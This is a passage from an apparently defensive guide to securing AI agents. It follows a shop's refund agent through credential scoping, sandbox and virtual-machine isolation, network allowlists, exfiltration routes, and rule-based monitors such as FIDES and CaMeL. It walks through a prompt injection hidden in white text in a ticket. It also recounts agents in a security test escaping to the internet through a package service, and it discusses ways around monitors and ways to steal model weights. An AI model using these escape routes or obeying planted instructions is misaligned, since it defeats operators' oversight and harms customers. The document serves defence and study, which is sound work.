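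Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that identifies a thing and carries the permission to use it. The compiler would have received one capability for its statistics file and another, from the customer, for the debugging output. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) recommends capabilities for AI agents too. At the shop, the ticket system has the logged-in customer's identity, so it could create a permission covering that customer's orders and attach it to the agent's session. Each ticket should get a fresh session, because an agent with permissions for two customers could use the wrong one.

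### Narrowing what each credential allows

The most direct way to limit misuse of a credential is to narrow its scope, meaning what it permits. OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for delegating access, lets a service issue a token with limited rights, so nobody has to share a password. The shop's token might permit refunds but no other payments. NIST says that static API keys, the fixed strings many services accept, give broad access without such limits. It adds that switching to OAuth doesn't automatically solve the problem, because organizations often grant roles that are too broad.

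A credential can be limited to a single payment. Kasselman and colleagues recommend transaction tokens for requests that pass through several internal services. A token can specify the amount, so a thief who finds one in a log can't use it to turn a €40 refund into a €400 one.

A short lifetime limits how long a stolen token works. Kasselman and colleagues require an expiry time on every agent credential and advise against static API keys, which tend to be long-lived and hard to replace. Expiry does little to restrain the agent itself while its session keeps getting new tokens, because a misaligned model can do as much harm with a series of five-minute tokens as with one that lasts all day.

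Most tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. The shop can bind a token to a private key with a method such as Demonstrating Proof of Possession, which requires the holder to prove control of the key when using the token. A stolen token is then useless without the key. The private key has to stay with the broker, because if the agent's code can read it, the code can send out both the token and the key.

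Many people give an agent their own login. NIST objects that the agent can then impersonate them, and that nobody can tell afterwards which of them did what. In Kasselman and colleagues' scheme, the token names both the agent and the user it acts for, and the service has to consider both when deciding what to allow. If a support worker may refund up to €100 and the agent up to €50, the service can apply the lower limit. When the agent runs overnight with no support worker involved, it needs permissions of its own. Anthropic considers it an open question whether agents should have their own identity or inherit the user's permissions, and suggests the answer may be a blend.

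Each agent should have its own identity. Carleton (2026), in *Workload Authorization Grant*, explains that this often doesn't happen because the person who creates an agent usually isn't authorized to set up its credentials. The agents then end up sharing one credential, so the services they use can't tell them apart. Carleton proposes that the platform hosting the agents sign a short-lived statement identifying each one. A service would approve the platform once and then accept its new agents without further registration.

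If each agent had its own identity, the shop could cut off the support agent without stopping the one that edits the help pages. The shop would still need one refund limit shared by all agents, because if each had its own allowance, an agent that could start new agents could multiply the total available for refunds. By default, Docker makes a stored service key available to every sandbox, but the user can restrict it to one.

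### Where the standards stand

No finished standard covers all of this. The IETF's working group on workload identity, which deals with how running programs identify themselves to each other, has adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, and by September 2026 a working-group version had replaced the original. The draft combines existing standards and adds no new protocol, so much of its advice is usable now. Carleton's proposal is at a much earlier stage, with most sections still placeholders, and doesn't represent the position of Anthropic, Carleton's employer.

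NIST is also working on guidance. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how identity standards apply to agents. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST finalized guidelines on protecting access tokens in September (NIST, 2026) and published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) in October.

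Consumer agents are the least settled area. A company can register the agents it runs itself, but an online shop may not be able to tell a customer from an agent using that customer's password. For its own support agent, the shop can already ask a supplier whether tokens identify the agent, how quickly they expire, and whether code written by the model can read them.

### How much the agent could lose

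With these controls in place, the shop can calculate its worst case. Suppose a refund can be at most €50, the agent can make 20 an hour, and the shop can end its access within 30 minutes of the first bad refund. The most it can lose is

€50 × 20 per hour × 0.5 hours = €500.

This is correct only if the limiter spaces refunds at least three minutes apart. The agent can then make at most ten refunds, at minutes 0, 3, 6 and so on up to 27, before its access ends. In general, if each refund is capped at *c*, refunds are at least *g* minutes apart and access ends after *T* minutes, the loss is at most *c* × ⌈*T*/*g*⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.

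The possible loss under a limit of "20 refunds an hour" depends on how the limiter counts. If it allows 20 refunds in any 60 minutes, the agent could make all 20 in the first minute, for a loss of €1,000. If the count resets on the hour, the agent could make 20 refunds just before the reset and 20 just after, for a loss of €2,000.

Each number needs a component outside the model to enforce it:

| Limit | What enforces it | If the limit is only in the system prompt |
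|---|---|---|
| €50 per refund | The refund tool, which reads the amount before adding the key | Ten refunds of any size the payment service accepts |
| One refund every three minutes | A counter in the refund tool, shared by all of the agent's sessions | As many €50 refunds as the service can process in 30 minutes |
| Access ends within 30 minutes | An alarm or a person to notice, then the broker and the token issuer to cut access | €50 every three minutes for as long as the agent continues |

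Suppose the €50 cap is only in the prompt and the largest orders cost €900. An adversary choosing the model's outputs could ignore the prompt and refund ten of those orders, for a loss of €9,000. The earlier cap of €2,000 a day would reduce that loss, but only if it is enforced outside the model.

The 30 minutes must include the time it takes to notice the problem. In Carleton's scheme, the platform cuts off an agent by refusing to sign new statements for it. Access can continue until the last statement expires, and then for the lifetime of any token issued before then. If the shop takes ten minutes to notice, statements last five minutes and tokens last fifteen, the total is 30 minutes. If nobody notices until morning, the agent has time to reach the daily cap, which it can do in under two hours.

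Stored copies can delay the effect of deleting a key. When Docker's proxy fetches a service key from an outside password manager, it keeps the key for 55 minutes by default. If the shop deletes the key only from the password manager, the proxy could keep using its copy long enough to make 19 more refunds, worth €950 in total. Cancelling the key at the payment service avoids this.

### Signs that the separation has failed

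Some faults are easy to find once someone looks for them:

- **Inherited environment variables.** A developer starts the harness from a command line that already holds the payment key, and every program the agent runs inherits it. Printing the variables from inside the agent's environment will show this.
- **Keys in repositories or logs.** Besides old versions of files, the shop should search command histories, since Docker warns that typing a key as part of a command can save it there. Kasselman and colleagues advise logging a token's identifier or a hash (a fingerprint that doesn't reveal it) in place of the token.
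- **Shared service accounts.** If the payment service's log shows one name for the agent, the nightly job and the staff, nobody can trace a bad refund to its source. Revoking the agent's access would also stop everyone else's.
- **A broker the agent can reconfigure.** Docker's proxy can get a key by running a helper program on the host. If that program is in a folder the agent can write to, the agent can replace it, and the host will run the agent's version with access to the keys. Docker therefore tells users to keep helpers, and any code or settings they load, outside such folders. The list of approved destinations needs the same protection, since an agent that could edit it could have the broker send the key to a server of its choice.

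## Limiting what the agent can reach

After the shop moves its keys to a broker, its agent can still run commands that read files, change them and open network connections. An adversary who chose the model's outputs could use those commands to do anything the machine allows. Isolation limits what the machine allows, whether the agent has been hijacked or the model is misaligned.

### Four levels of isolation

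Programs open files and send data by making requests, known as system calls, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* compares four kinds of isolation, which differ mainly in how much of the host machine's kernel the agent's code can reach.

The lightest form of isolation is an operating-system sandbox. The agent's commands run as ordinary programs on the host, and the kernel applies extra rules to them. Anthropic's sandbox runtime, for example, limits a program to listed folders and sends its traffic through a proxy that permits only certain domains. A container gives the agent its own view of the files, the running programs and the network. In both cases, system calls still go to the host's kernel, so a flaw in the kernel could let the agent escape.

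gVisor adds a layer between a container and the host's kernel. It answers most system calls itself, so malicious code would first have to find a flaw in gVisor and would then have only limited access to the real kernel.

A virtual machine has its own kernel, running on imitated hardware. An agent that exploits a flaw in that kernel controls the virtual machine but not the host. The shop then has to trust the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) and the code that imitates devices such as disks. Anthropic points out that a virtual machine isn't automatically safer than gVisor. Firecracker, which runs very small virtual machines, leaves out unnecessary devices so there is less to attack.

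| Level | What must be correct for the agent to stay inside | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | The host's kernel and the sandbox's rules | Very low |
| Container | The host's kernel, the container software and its settings | Low |
| Container with gVisor | gVisor, its settings and the part of the host's kernel it uses | Almost none for pure computation, about 2× for simple system calls, up to 10–200× for opening and closing many files |
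| Virtual machine | The hypervisor, the imitated devices and the settings | High in general, though Firecracker starts in under 125 milliseconds |

A support agent probably spends most of its time waiting for the model and the database, so the shop could use either of the stronger levels without slowing the agent much. gVisor would slow down a job that compiles thousands of small files more.

Settings appear in every row because a wrong one can undo the other protections. Anthropic rates containers as "setup dependent" and the two stronger levels as excellent only with correct setup. Its sample container runs the agent without administrator rights, makes the system files read-only, caps memory and the number of processes, and has no network access. But if someone mounts a folder of cloud credentials into that container, making the folder visible inside it, the agent can still read the credentials.

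The shop also needs to know which parts of the agent are inside the boundary. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only the shell commands the model writes. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's file-editing tools, connections to outside tools and hooks (commands the harness runs automatically at set moments) run directly on the host. Anthropic considers this sandbox insufficient for fully unattended work and recommends running the whole program inside a container, a virtual machine or the sandbox runtime. A supplier who says an agent "runs in a sandbox" may mean either arrangement.

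### What still holds after the agent takes over

Suppose the agent finds a flaw and becomes root, the administrator account with full control, inside its virtual machine. It can then switch off anything the machine's own kernel enforces, including file permissions and any firewall running inside the machine.

An agent with root inside a virtual machine has no power over the host. If the host gave the machine only a direct link to a proxy on the host, and no network card, the agent can't add a network card. If the host shares a folder but refuses writes to it, the agent can mark the folder as writable inside the machine, but the host will still refuse the writes. Claude Cowork's virtual machine has six main isolation mechanisms. Anthropic enforces two of them outside the machine's kernel, so they would still work if the agent became root. It kept the other four minimal because it relies mostly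 on the outer two.

For each control, the shop should find out which computer or process enforces it and which accounts can change it. A control that root inside the agent's environment can change still stops a clumsy agent and slows a skilled one. But it passes the adversary test only if the shop assumes that the agent never becomes root, and that assumption gets weaker as models get better at finding software flaws.

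### Three products with three boundaries

Anthropic chose a different boundary for each of its main agent products, depending on what the agent needs and how much its user can be expected to notice.

| | claude.ai | Claude Code | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the agent's code runs | Anthropic's servers | The developer's computer | The user's computer |
| Boundary | Container with gVisor, wiped after each session | Operating-system sandbox plus permission prompts | Virtual machine |
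| What a bad action can damage | The container | The local workspace | The folders the user has shared |
| Overhead | Starting a container | Low | Starting a full virtual machine |
| What it asks of the user | Nothing | Reading and judging shell commands | Nothing |

Claude Code at first needed permission for any write, command or network connection. Anthropic later added a sandbox that allows writing only inside the workspace and denies network access by default. Permission prompts fell by 84%, because the agent no longer needed permission for actions that the sandbox had made fairly harmless.

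Cowork is for office workers, who can't be expected to know what a line of shell code will delete, so Anthropic gave it a boundary that doesn't depend on their judgement. The shop's agent works overnight with nobody watching, so it needs the same kind of boundary, even though the shop employs developers who could read its commands during the day.

### Access to files

For files, least privilege means sharing only the folders the job requires and giving each one a suitable access mode. Cowork offers read-only, read-write, and read-write without deletion. The last mode stops an agent from deleting files but may not protect their contents, since an agent that can write to a file can usually empty it. For the help pages, the shop might prefer an overlay, which Anthropic recommends when someone wants to review changes first. The agent appears to edit the real files, but its changes go into a separate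 layer that the shop can inspect and apply or discard.

A symbolic link is a file that points to another location, so a link inside a shared folder can bypass a check on file locations by leading outside the folder. Anthropic advises following every link to its real destination before checking whether that destination is permitted. If the check comes first, it covers only the link's own location, and the program then opens a destination that was never checked.

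Settings files and start-up scripts need the same protection as the broker's helper programs, because other software may later run, outside the sandbox, what the agent wrote there. Anthropic's sandbox runtime blocks writes to several such files in the main project folder, even if the operator has permitted them, including the scripts that the version-control program Git runs automatically, the shell's start-up files and the list of tool servers.

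This protection has gaps. On macOS the runtime checks each write as it happens, so it also protects folders that the agent creates during a session. On Linux it builds the list of protected files once, at launch, so it doesn't protect anything the agent creates afterwards. The operator also has to protect some of Claude Code's other configuration files by hand. Anthropic recommends reviewing the writable folders after every unattended run.

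A settings file can also come from outside. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that involved code running before the user had agreed to trust a folder. In the simplest case, a developer downloaded someone else's repository, and Claude Code read the repository's settings file at start-up and ran a command in it. Claude Code now reads such files only after the user has agreed to trust the folder. For the shop, the safest arrangement is to keep the harness's settings in a folder that the agent can't write to and that doesn't come from a repository.

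The boundary's settings can also fail to load without producing an error. If the sandbox runtime finds no settings file in the usual place, it starts with strict defaults that block network access and allow writing only in a few folders of its own. If the file exists but is damaged, the runtime won't start. Both behaviors are safe, but Anthropic warns that starting without an error doesn't prove that the operator's settings have loaded.

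### Access to the network

Network rules can block every connection except the few that the agent's work requires, or allow every connection except those to a list of forbidden sites. The second approach fails as soon as the agent finds a site that nobody thought to forbid.

Anthropic's guide describes a strict version in which the container has no network, so even looking up a domain name fails. The only way out is through a socket, a local connection point, to a proxy on the host. The proxy checks each destination against an allowlist, adds credentials where the broker permits it, and logs the request.

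Removing the container's network access matters more than configuring the proxy. Operators can set environment variables that tell programs to use a proxy, but some programs ignore these variables and connect directly. Such a program would bypass the allowlist if the container had an open network, but without a network it stops working and somebody notices.

By default, the sandbox runtime's proxy relies on the hostname that the agent's program supplies and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may therefore be able to reach hosts outside the allowlist. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can check where a request is really going, but this requires managing certificates.

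A connection to the model's provider is almost unavoidable because the harness has to send text to the model. Anthropic notes that isolation doesn't change what goes to the provider. If the agent reads a customer's address, the provider receives it. The shop can avoid this only by running a model on its own machines or by keeping the address away from the agent.

### Everything an allowed domain can do

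In the Cowork case from the previous section, planted instructions got the agent to send a user's files out through Anthropic's own domain. The allowlist correctly permitted that domain, but this also permitted uploads to any Anthropic customer's account. Anthropic concluded that each allowlist entry is better understood as granting every function anyone can reach through that domain. It had previously thought of the entries as places Claude could talk to.

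The proxy that Anthropic added decrypts traffic to Anthropic's service and accepts only one session's token, which limits the agent's access to the domain to that session. It also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch data from another address, since the agent could use those servers to reach places it can't reach directly.

Anthropic put the proxy in the virtual machine because its servers can't tell Cowork requests from any other customer's. But the shop should put its own proxy on the host, because the host can also identify which virtual machine sent each request, and root inside the machine can't tamper with a proxy there.

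The shop can test its allowlist by asking, for each domain, whether a stranger could read what the agent writes there. If the shop allows all of a public code-hosting site so that the agent can update the help pages, the agent can also write to any other repository there for which it has a key, including a stranger's. A custom tool that can update only the shop's own repository prevents this. The same applies to email services, online forms and file-sharing sites. A domain that belongs to the shop and serves only the shop is much easier to reason about, though the shop still needs to check its functions.

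### Indirect ways out

An agent with no internet connection may still be able to use a service that has one. Developers often give isolated machines a package mirror, an internal server that holds copies of public software libraries. The mirror contacts the internet each time someone requests a library it hasn't stored yet.

OpenAI's research environment worked this way until July 2026. Each run of a model had its own container, whose network limits OpenAI controlled separately. Some workloads also needed software packages or web pages, so OpenAI provided an internal package service and a web cache with central controls. OpenAI says this arrangement balanced security and usefulness, given its understanding of the threat at the time. Then agents in a security test reached the internet by exploiting the package service.

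A diagram makes such routes easier to find. It has a point for the agent, one for each service and one for the internet, with an arrow from one point to another wherever the first can send the second a request. If any chain of arrows leads from the agent to the internet, then "no internet access" is true only as long as some service along the chain does not relay what it receives. That service belongs to the trusted base, and it may be a large commercial product that was not designed to withstand a hostile user.

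For the support agent, the diagram might produce a list like this:

| Service the agent can use | What that service can reach | A possible fix |
|---|---|---|
| Package mirror | Public software registries | Install the packages in advance and remove the agent's access |
| Preview tool for help pages | Any address that a page mentions | Run it without a network |
| Ticket system | Customers, by email | Hold replies until a monitor releases them |
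| Shared log server | Other agents that read the logs | Let the agent add entries but not read them |

The last row concerns a different kind of escape, through a service that one agent can write to and another can read. Such a service can carry hijacked text or a password from the first agent to the second, even if the two have no network connection to each other. The fix in that row stops the support agent from receiving messages this way, but to stop it from sending them, the shop also has to consider who reads the log.

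### How OpenAI rebuilt its research network

Within days of finding the problem, OpenAI required every workload in that environment to run in its own small virtual machine, initially denied all outbound connections, and blocked the package service, which it later removed. In August it set out a new architecture designed on the basis that any single workload, service or machine may already be compromised, including through an unknown flaw.

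High-risk or untrusted code written by models has to run inside a virtual machine. The sandbox and the infrastructure of the surrounding cluster each limit the code's network access. The sandbox doesn't control the cluster's limits, so an agent that breaks out of the sandbox should still face them.

The second layer adds more protection the more independent it is of the first. If each layer has a 5% chance of containing a flaw the agent could find, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both layers fail is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. But if there is a 2% chance of a flaw that opens both, such as an administrator's key that works on either layer, the chance that both fail is at least 2%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones, but they illustrate why removing shared keys and shared software can matter more than adding a third layer.

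OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that these workloads can still reach. High-risk workloads may have no direct or indirect internet access, and the only web content they can get comes from a cached service for specific tasks. Other research workloads can get permission for live fetching case by case. Live fetching can send data out, because the agent chooses the address that the outside server receives and can put data in it, whereas a cache that returns only stored pages sends nothing out.

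The last part of the design is to keep workloads, and any services they compromise, from changing their own boundaries. This is harder in cloud networks because software can reconfigure them, so a program with the right cloud permissions can open a new route without breaking through a firewall. During its first response, OpenAI blocked the creation of internet-facing load balancers (components that accept and distribute traffic). In the new design, gateways and independent firewalls enforce the limits, and further controls are meant to stop workloads from creating new ways out.

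OpenAI says it wants even a fully compromised cluster to have "minimal, if any, paths outward". It reports that some of these changes are still under way, so its report is good evidence of what OpenAI thinks went wrong but only weak evidence of how well the changes work.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company's computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default, that its internal services must verify each other's identity, and that it has retired some shared services. Anthropic has also moved its riskiest internal security tests to stronger isolation. It acknowledges that it had largely relied on one layer of protection for these tests, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside testers to block every connection by default except the one to the model's own service, and to verify this before every test.

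This kind of verification takes little effort. In its April 2026 risk update, Anthropic describes automatic tests that run when someone changes its infrastructure code and check that machines that aren't supposed to exchange traffic can't. The shop could do the same each night by trying, from inside the agent's environment, to reach an outside address, the payment service and the neighbouring servers. An unexpected success should raise an alarm. The test can show that a known route is closed, but it can't rule out a route that needs an undiscovered flaw.

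### Limiting how fast data can leave

Some systems can't close every connection. They can still limit how much data leaves per second, which helps if the thing worth stealing is very large. Sending *S* bytes at *r* bytes per second takes *S*/*r* seconds. For two terabytes at 100 kilobytes a second, that is

2,000,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 20,000,000 seconds,

or about 231 days. A 40-byte key, at the same rate, is gone in less than a thousandth of a second.

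A bandwidth limit wouldn't protect the shop's secrets, because they are too small. The names and addresses of 50,000 customers, at 200 bytes each, come to ten megabytes, which the agent could send out in 100 seconds under the limit. The shop therefore needs to keep that data out of the agent's reach.

Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are large enough to protect in this way. Whoever has a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic announced preliminary limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. Security systems can detect a theft in progress from unusually heavy traffic and block it. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough over time that stealing the weights unnoticed would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise taken over much of its systems.

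The limit and the alarm depend on each other. If the alarm stops the transfer after a day, a thief copying 100 kilobytes a second will have taken 8.64 gigabytes, about 0.4% of the two terabytes. Without an alarm, the thief could eventually take the whole model. The limit also has to cover all routes together, because a hundred machines, each allowed 100 kilobytes a second, could send out the whole model in a little over two days. A compressed copy would take even less time.

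Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the actual rate, so outsiders can't do this calculation for its systems. The Anthropic report published alongside it calls the control experimental and says that weights may eventually have to move to networks with no outside connection. The report also says that to set the limits, engineers had to find out what data was leaving the company's systems and why, which improved their ability to detect and respond to attacks.

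The bandwidth limits were still in place in February 2026, when Anthropic said in its risk report that they made the theft of "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect, a more modest description than the hope of 2025. Anthropic also said that its security programme didn't cover the most capable state attackers or insiders with continuing access to the systems that process the weights. In April, when it assessed the risk that a model might copy itself out, it rated weight security, together with its monitoring and other blocking measures, as only a weak source of assurance. Anthropic listed bandwidth limits among its controls again in August, according to ai.rud.is' commentary on that month's report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of the ten controls listed, without identifying which six, so readers can't tell whether the bandwidth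 limits are among them.

### What isolation costs in usefulness

Each limit in this section blocks some legitimate work. For example, claude.ai's containers put almost nothing on the user's side at risk, but they have no lasting workspace and no access to the user's own files. People respond to such limits by asking for exceptions. In 2025, Anthropic listed reducing the exceptions and bypasses to its own controls among the work it still had to do.

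At first, the entire Cowork agent ran inside a virtual machine, including the loop that calls the model. If the machine failed to start, Cowork was unusable and couldn't even help the user find out why. To avoid this, Anthropic moved the loop to the host and left only code execution inside the virtual machine. Anthropic says this had minimal effect on security because the virtual machine still limits what the agent's code can do.

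That seems right for the code. But the program that reads the model's output now runs on the host, so it is part of the trusted base, and a flaw in it could expose the host directly. Anthropic also moved local tool servers out of the virtual machine, since some of them have to work with other programs on the computer, and it now treats them like any other software a user chooses to install. If one of those servers can read the whole disk, the agent can request files through it that the virtual machine would have hidden. An administrator who wants the virtual machine to actually limit what the agent can reach has to control which servers staff can install.

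### When isolation hides the agent from security software

Many companies run endpoint detection and response software on their computers. It monitors running programs for signs of an attack and often alerts a security team within minutes. When companies evaluated Cowork, their security teams asked why this software couldn't monitor what the agent was doing. The agent runs in a virtual machine, and the isolation that contains it also blocks the security software. From the host, all of the agent's activity looks like a single program, the hypervisor.

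Anthropic currently lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but it admits that this is not the same as live monitoring. A company that has to show auditors what happens on every computer may find this unacceptable and either refuse the product or choose a weaker boundary that lets its tools monitor activity inside.

A sensor inside the virtual machine restores much of the detail, including which programs the agent started and which files they opened. But an agent that becomes root can switch the sensor off or feed it false information. A sensor on the host is protected from this but records much less detail. It can record how much data the agent sent and where, and a proxy that decrypts the traffic can record the requests themselves, but neither records what the agent did with a file that never left the machine.

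The shop can reasonably use both, and it should decide in advance which one to trust if they disagree. If the log from inside the virtual machine shows little activity overnight but the proxy on the host counted four thousand requests, the proxy's count is probably right.

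## Checking each action against rules the agent cannot change

An agent in a well-built virtual machine, with no keys of its own, can still issue bad refunds, because issuing refunds is its job. The shop has to decide whether to allow each action that the boundary lets the agent attempt. A monitor that the agent cannot change can make that decision by applying rules. Published designs differ mainly in what the rules can depend on and who writes them.

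### Two rules for the support agent

The rules below run in the refund tool and the email tool, both outside the agent's environment. The ticket system sets `customer` when it opens a session for a ticket, so the model can't choose it.

```
refund(order, amount):
    refuse unless owner(order) = customer
    refuse if amount > 50
    refuse if refunded(order) + amount > paid(order)
    otherwise pay the card that paid for the order

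reply(text):
    refuse unless customer is in readers(text)
    otherwise email text to the customer's own address
```

Here `readers(text)` means the people who may see everything that went into the text.

Suppose a customer called Dana writes that order 4417, which cost €40, never came. Below the complaint, in white letters that staff won't notice but the model will read, the ticket tells the agent to refund order 4418 as well and to paste the staff's notes about Dana into its reply. The model obeys completely:

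1. The agent requests a €45 refund on order 4418. The database lists another customer as the owner, so the tool refuses.
2. The agent requests €40 on order 4417. The request passes all three checks, and Dana gets the money.
3. The agent writes a reply that quotes a staff note. Only staff may read the note, so the tool refuses to send the reply.
4. The agent receives the refusal, writes a plain apology instead, and the tool sends it.

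The refund rule passes the adversary test because it uses only the shop's own records. The reply rule is harder to enforce because some component has to work out what went into the text. A simple search would find a note that the agent copied word for word but would miss a paraphrase.

### Rules for each call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a general system for rules like the one on refunds. Each rule names a tool, sets conditions on its arguments, and either allows or forbids the calls that meet them. Progent checks each call against the forbidding rules first, then the allowing ones, and blocks any call that matches no rule. When a call is blocked, the agent by default gets an explanation and can continue with the rest of its task.

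A general assistant needs different rules for each request, so Progent has a language model write them. The model writes the initial rules from the user's request alone, before the agent has read anything else. It can propose changes after tool calls, but by then it may be reading text from an attacker.

Progent therefore compares the old and new rules with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of conditions. The solver looks for a call that the new rules would allow and the old ones would not. If the cap on refunds drops from €50 to €40, there is no such call, and the change takes effect automatically. If the cap rises to €60, a €55 refund is such a call, so the change needs approval. If *A(P)* is the set of calls that rules *P* allow, a change from *P* to *P′* is automatic only when

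*A(P′)* ⊆ *A(P)*.

The agent's permissions therefore can't grow without approval, even if an injection fools the model that proposes the changes. But Progent can be configured to approve every change automatically, and Shi and colleagues did this in their main tests to simulate a careless user. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with instructions planted in the data. With every change approved, the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. It was 2.5% with the initial rules frozen, and 0% with a person reviewing the initial rules and every expansion. Only 6% of the proposed changes were expansions, so the reviewer had fairly little to do.

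Rules that check each call separately can miss harm that builds up over several calls. *Trident* gives the example of payments that each stay under a cap but together exceed it. The shop's rule prevents this within a single order by looking up earlier refunds, and the shared hourly and daily refund limits apply across orders.

These rules work best when each tool does one clear thing. A call such as `refund(4417, 40)` specifies its target and amount, but *Tether* (2026) points out that shell commands are often ambiguous. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent's rules to an agent that works entirely through shell commands and found no measurable gain in security. The result covers only that adaptation, but it is a good reason to give the support agent a refund tool rather than a command line that can reach the payment service.

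### Labels that follow the data

The shop's reply rule needs a provenance label on each piece of data, recording where it came from and who may read it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built an agent called FIDES that works this way. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label can list its permitted readers. When FIDES combines data, the result is untrusted if any part is untrusted, and only people who may read every part may read the result. If Dana and the staff may read an order, but only the staff may read a note about it, then the readers of a text based on both are

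{Dana, staff} ∩ {staff} = {staff}.

FIDES can't detect which parts of its input a language model used, so it gives the model's output the combined labels of everything in the model's context. If the agent writes a reply after reading the staff note, the reply is labeled staff-only, no matter how the model words it. But once the agent has read Dana's ticket, all its later actions count as untrusted, so a rule requiring refunds to have a trusted origin would block every refund.

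FIDES gets around this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the actions:

1. A tool fetches Dana's ticket. FIDES stores the text under a name such as `ticket_1` and gives the planner only the name.
2. The planner asks a separate model, which has no tools, whether `ticket_1` reports a missing parcel. The software restricts the answer to yes or no.
3. The planner reads the answer. It still has an untrusted label, but a rule can accept an untrusted yes or no while refusing untrusted free text, because a single bit can't carry an instruction.
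4. The planner calls the refund tool with the order number that the ticket system supplied.

The white text in Dana's ticket could still turn a no into a yes, but it couldn't introduce order 4418.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They left out the restricted yes-or-no answers, which few of the tasks needed. Against an agent with no defence, 152 injections succeeded. FIDES stopped all of them with its rules switched on. With the rules off, 21 succeeded, because the planner could ask to read the hidden text and then act on it.

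The rules also blocked a lot of legitimate work. The table gives the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels or rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Labels and rules, planner reads everything | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with untrusted text hidden | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

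Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules are meant to prevent. Other failures happened because the model sometimes confused the names of the stored texts. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41%.

FIDES stops the agent from sending data directly to anyone not permitted to read it, but the agent's choices can still reveal some of that data. If the agent gives instant refunds only to customers whom a staff note calls reliable, Dana can guess what the note says from whether the refund is instant. Costa and colleagues accepted such leaks because preventing them would mean blocking almost every outside action once the agent had read anything private.

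The labels also have to be correct. Narisetty and colleagues warn that FIDES's deployed form treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it. Treating unlabeled data as untrusted by default would be safer, because a missing label would then block some work instead of creating a vulnerability.

Even correct labels don't guarantee a sensible decision. In one banking task, the agent was supposed to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. It judged a transaction suspicious because of the large amount and changed the password without reading the transaction's description. FIDES allowed this because no untrusted text had influenced the decision.

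Some rules can check a value regardless of where it came from. *ConfGuard* (2026) describes a monitor for agents that plan machine maintenance. The monitor tests whether a value is physically consistent with a model of the machine. The shop does something similar when it compares a refund with the price of the order.

### Making the plan before reading anything

CaMeL, another design from 2025, fixes the whole plan before the agent reads any untrusted text. It works in four steps:

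1. A planner model reads only the user's request and writes a short program.
2. A restricted interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from.
3. When the program needs something from an untrusted text, a second model without tools extracts it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the origins of the arguments against the rules and refuses calls that break them.

An instruction in Dana's ticket can't add a step, because the planner has already finished. It can still corrupt a value that the second model extracts, such as an order number, so the interpreter has to check the arguments.

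For a missing parcel, the program might look up the order, check the delivery status, issue a refund and send a reply. The planner can write that program without reading Dana's ticket. But if a customer asks for three unrelated things, the planner has to read the ticket to choose the steps.

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack with the model o3, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes. No injection succeeded within CaMeL's threat model, although its developers showed that side channels could still leak information.

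CaMeL did much worse on tasks where the plan depended on what the agent read. Nearly all of the 45 tasks in ReplanInject, a benchmark included in *Trident*, are of this kind. With GPT-4.1, CaMeL completed its task in only 116 of 1,215 runs. In 574 runs it refused a call that contained nothing from the attacker, because the call depended on untrusted data. No attack succeeded, but an organization with this kind of work would have to do most of it by hand.

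### Holding an action until its consequences are clear

The monitor in KAIROS, the October 2026 design by Hempel and colleagues, checks file changes and network requests at the edge of the agent's virtual machine, so a script that the agent wrote gets the same check as a call to a tool. It can release an effect, refuse it, or defer the decision:

1. If a rule of the operator forbids the effect, the monitor refuses it.
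2. Otherwise, the monitor checks whether the values that steer the effect, such as a recipient or a command, match values from a trusted source.
3. It also checks whether the destination may receive the data.
4. If both checks succeed, the monitor releases the effect. If either fails, it defers it.

While a file change is on hold, KAIROS keeps it in a separate layer that only the agent can read. If the agent sends a request that changes something elsewhere, such as a refund, the request can wait at a proxy while the agent continues with a stand-in reply. A request for information requires an immediate decision, because the agent needs the actual answer. In Hempel and colleagues' tests, another language model makes the deferred decisions, though a person could make them too. If the decision is to refuse, KAIROS discards the file change or request and tells the agent.

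Deferral lets a monitor enforce rules that it couldn't enforce by allowing or refusing each effect immediately. Suppose the agent follows an online guide and adds a script to the help-page repository. The script downloads a second file and runs it. The file might check spelling or try to send out customer data, and the monitor can't distinguish these cases when the agent adds the script. If it must decide then, it must treat both cases the same way, so it either blocks a useful spelling checker or lets in a harmful script. If it can hold the change while the script runs, it can keep the script that checks spelling, and it can block the other script's attempt to send data and then discard that script.

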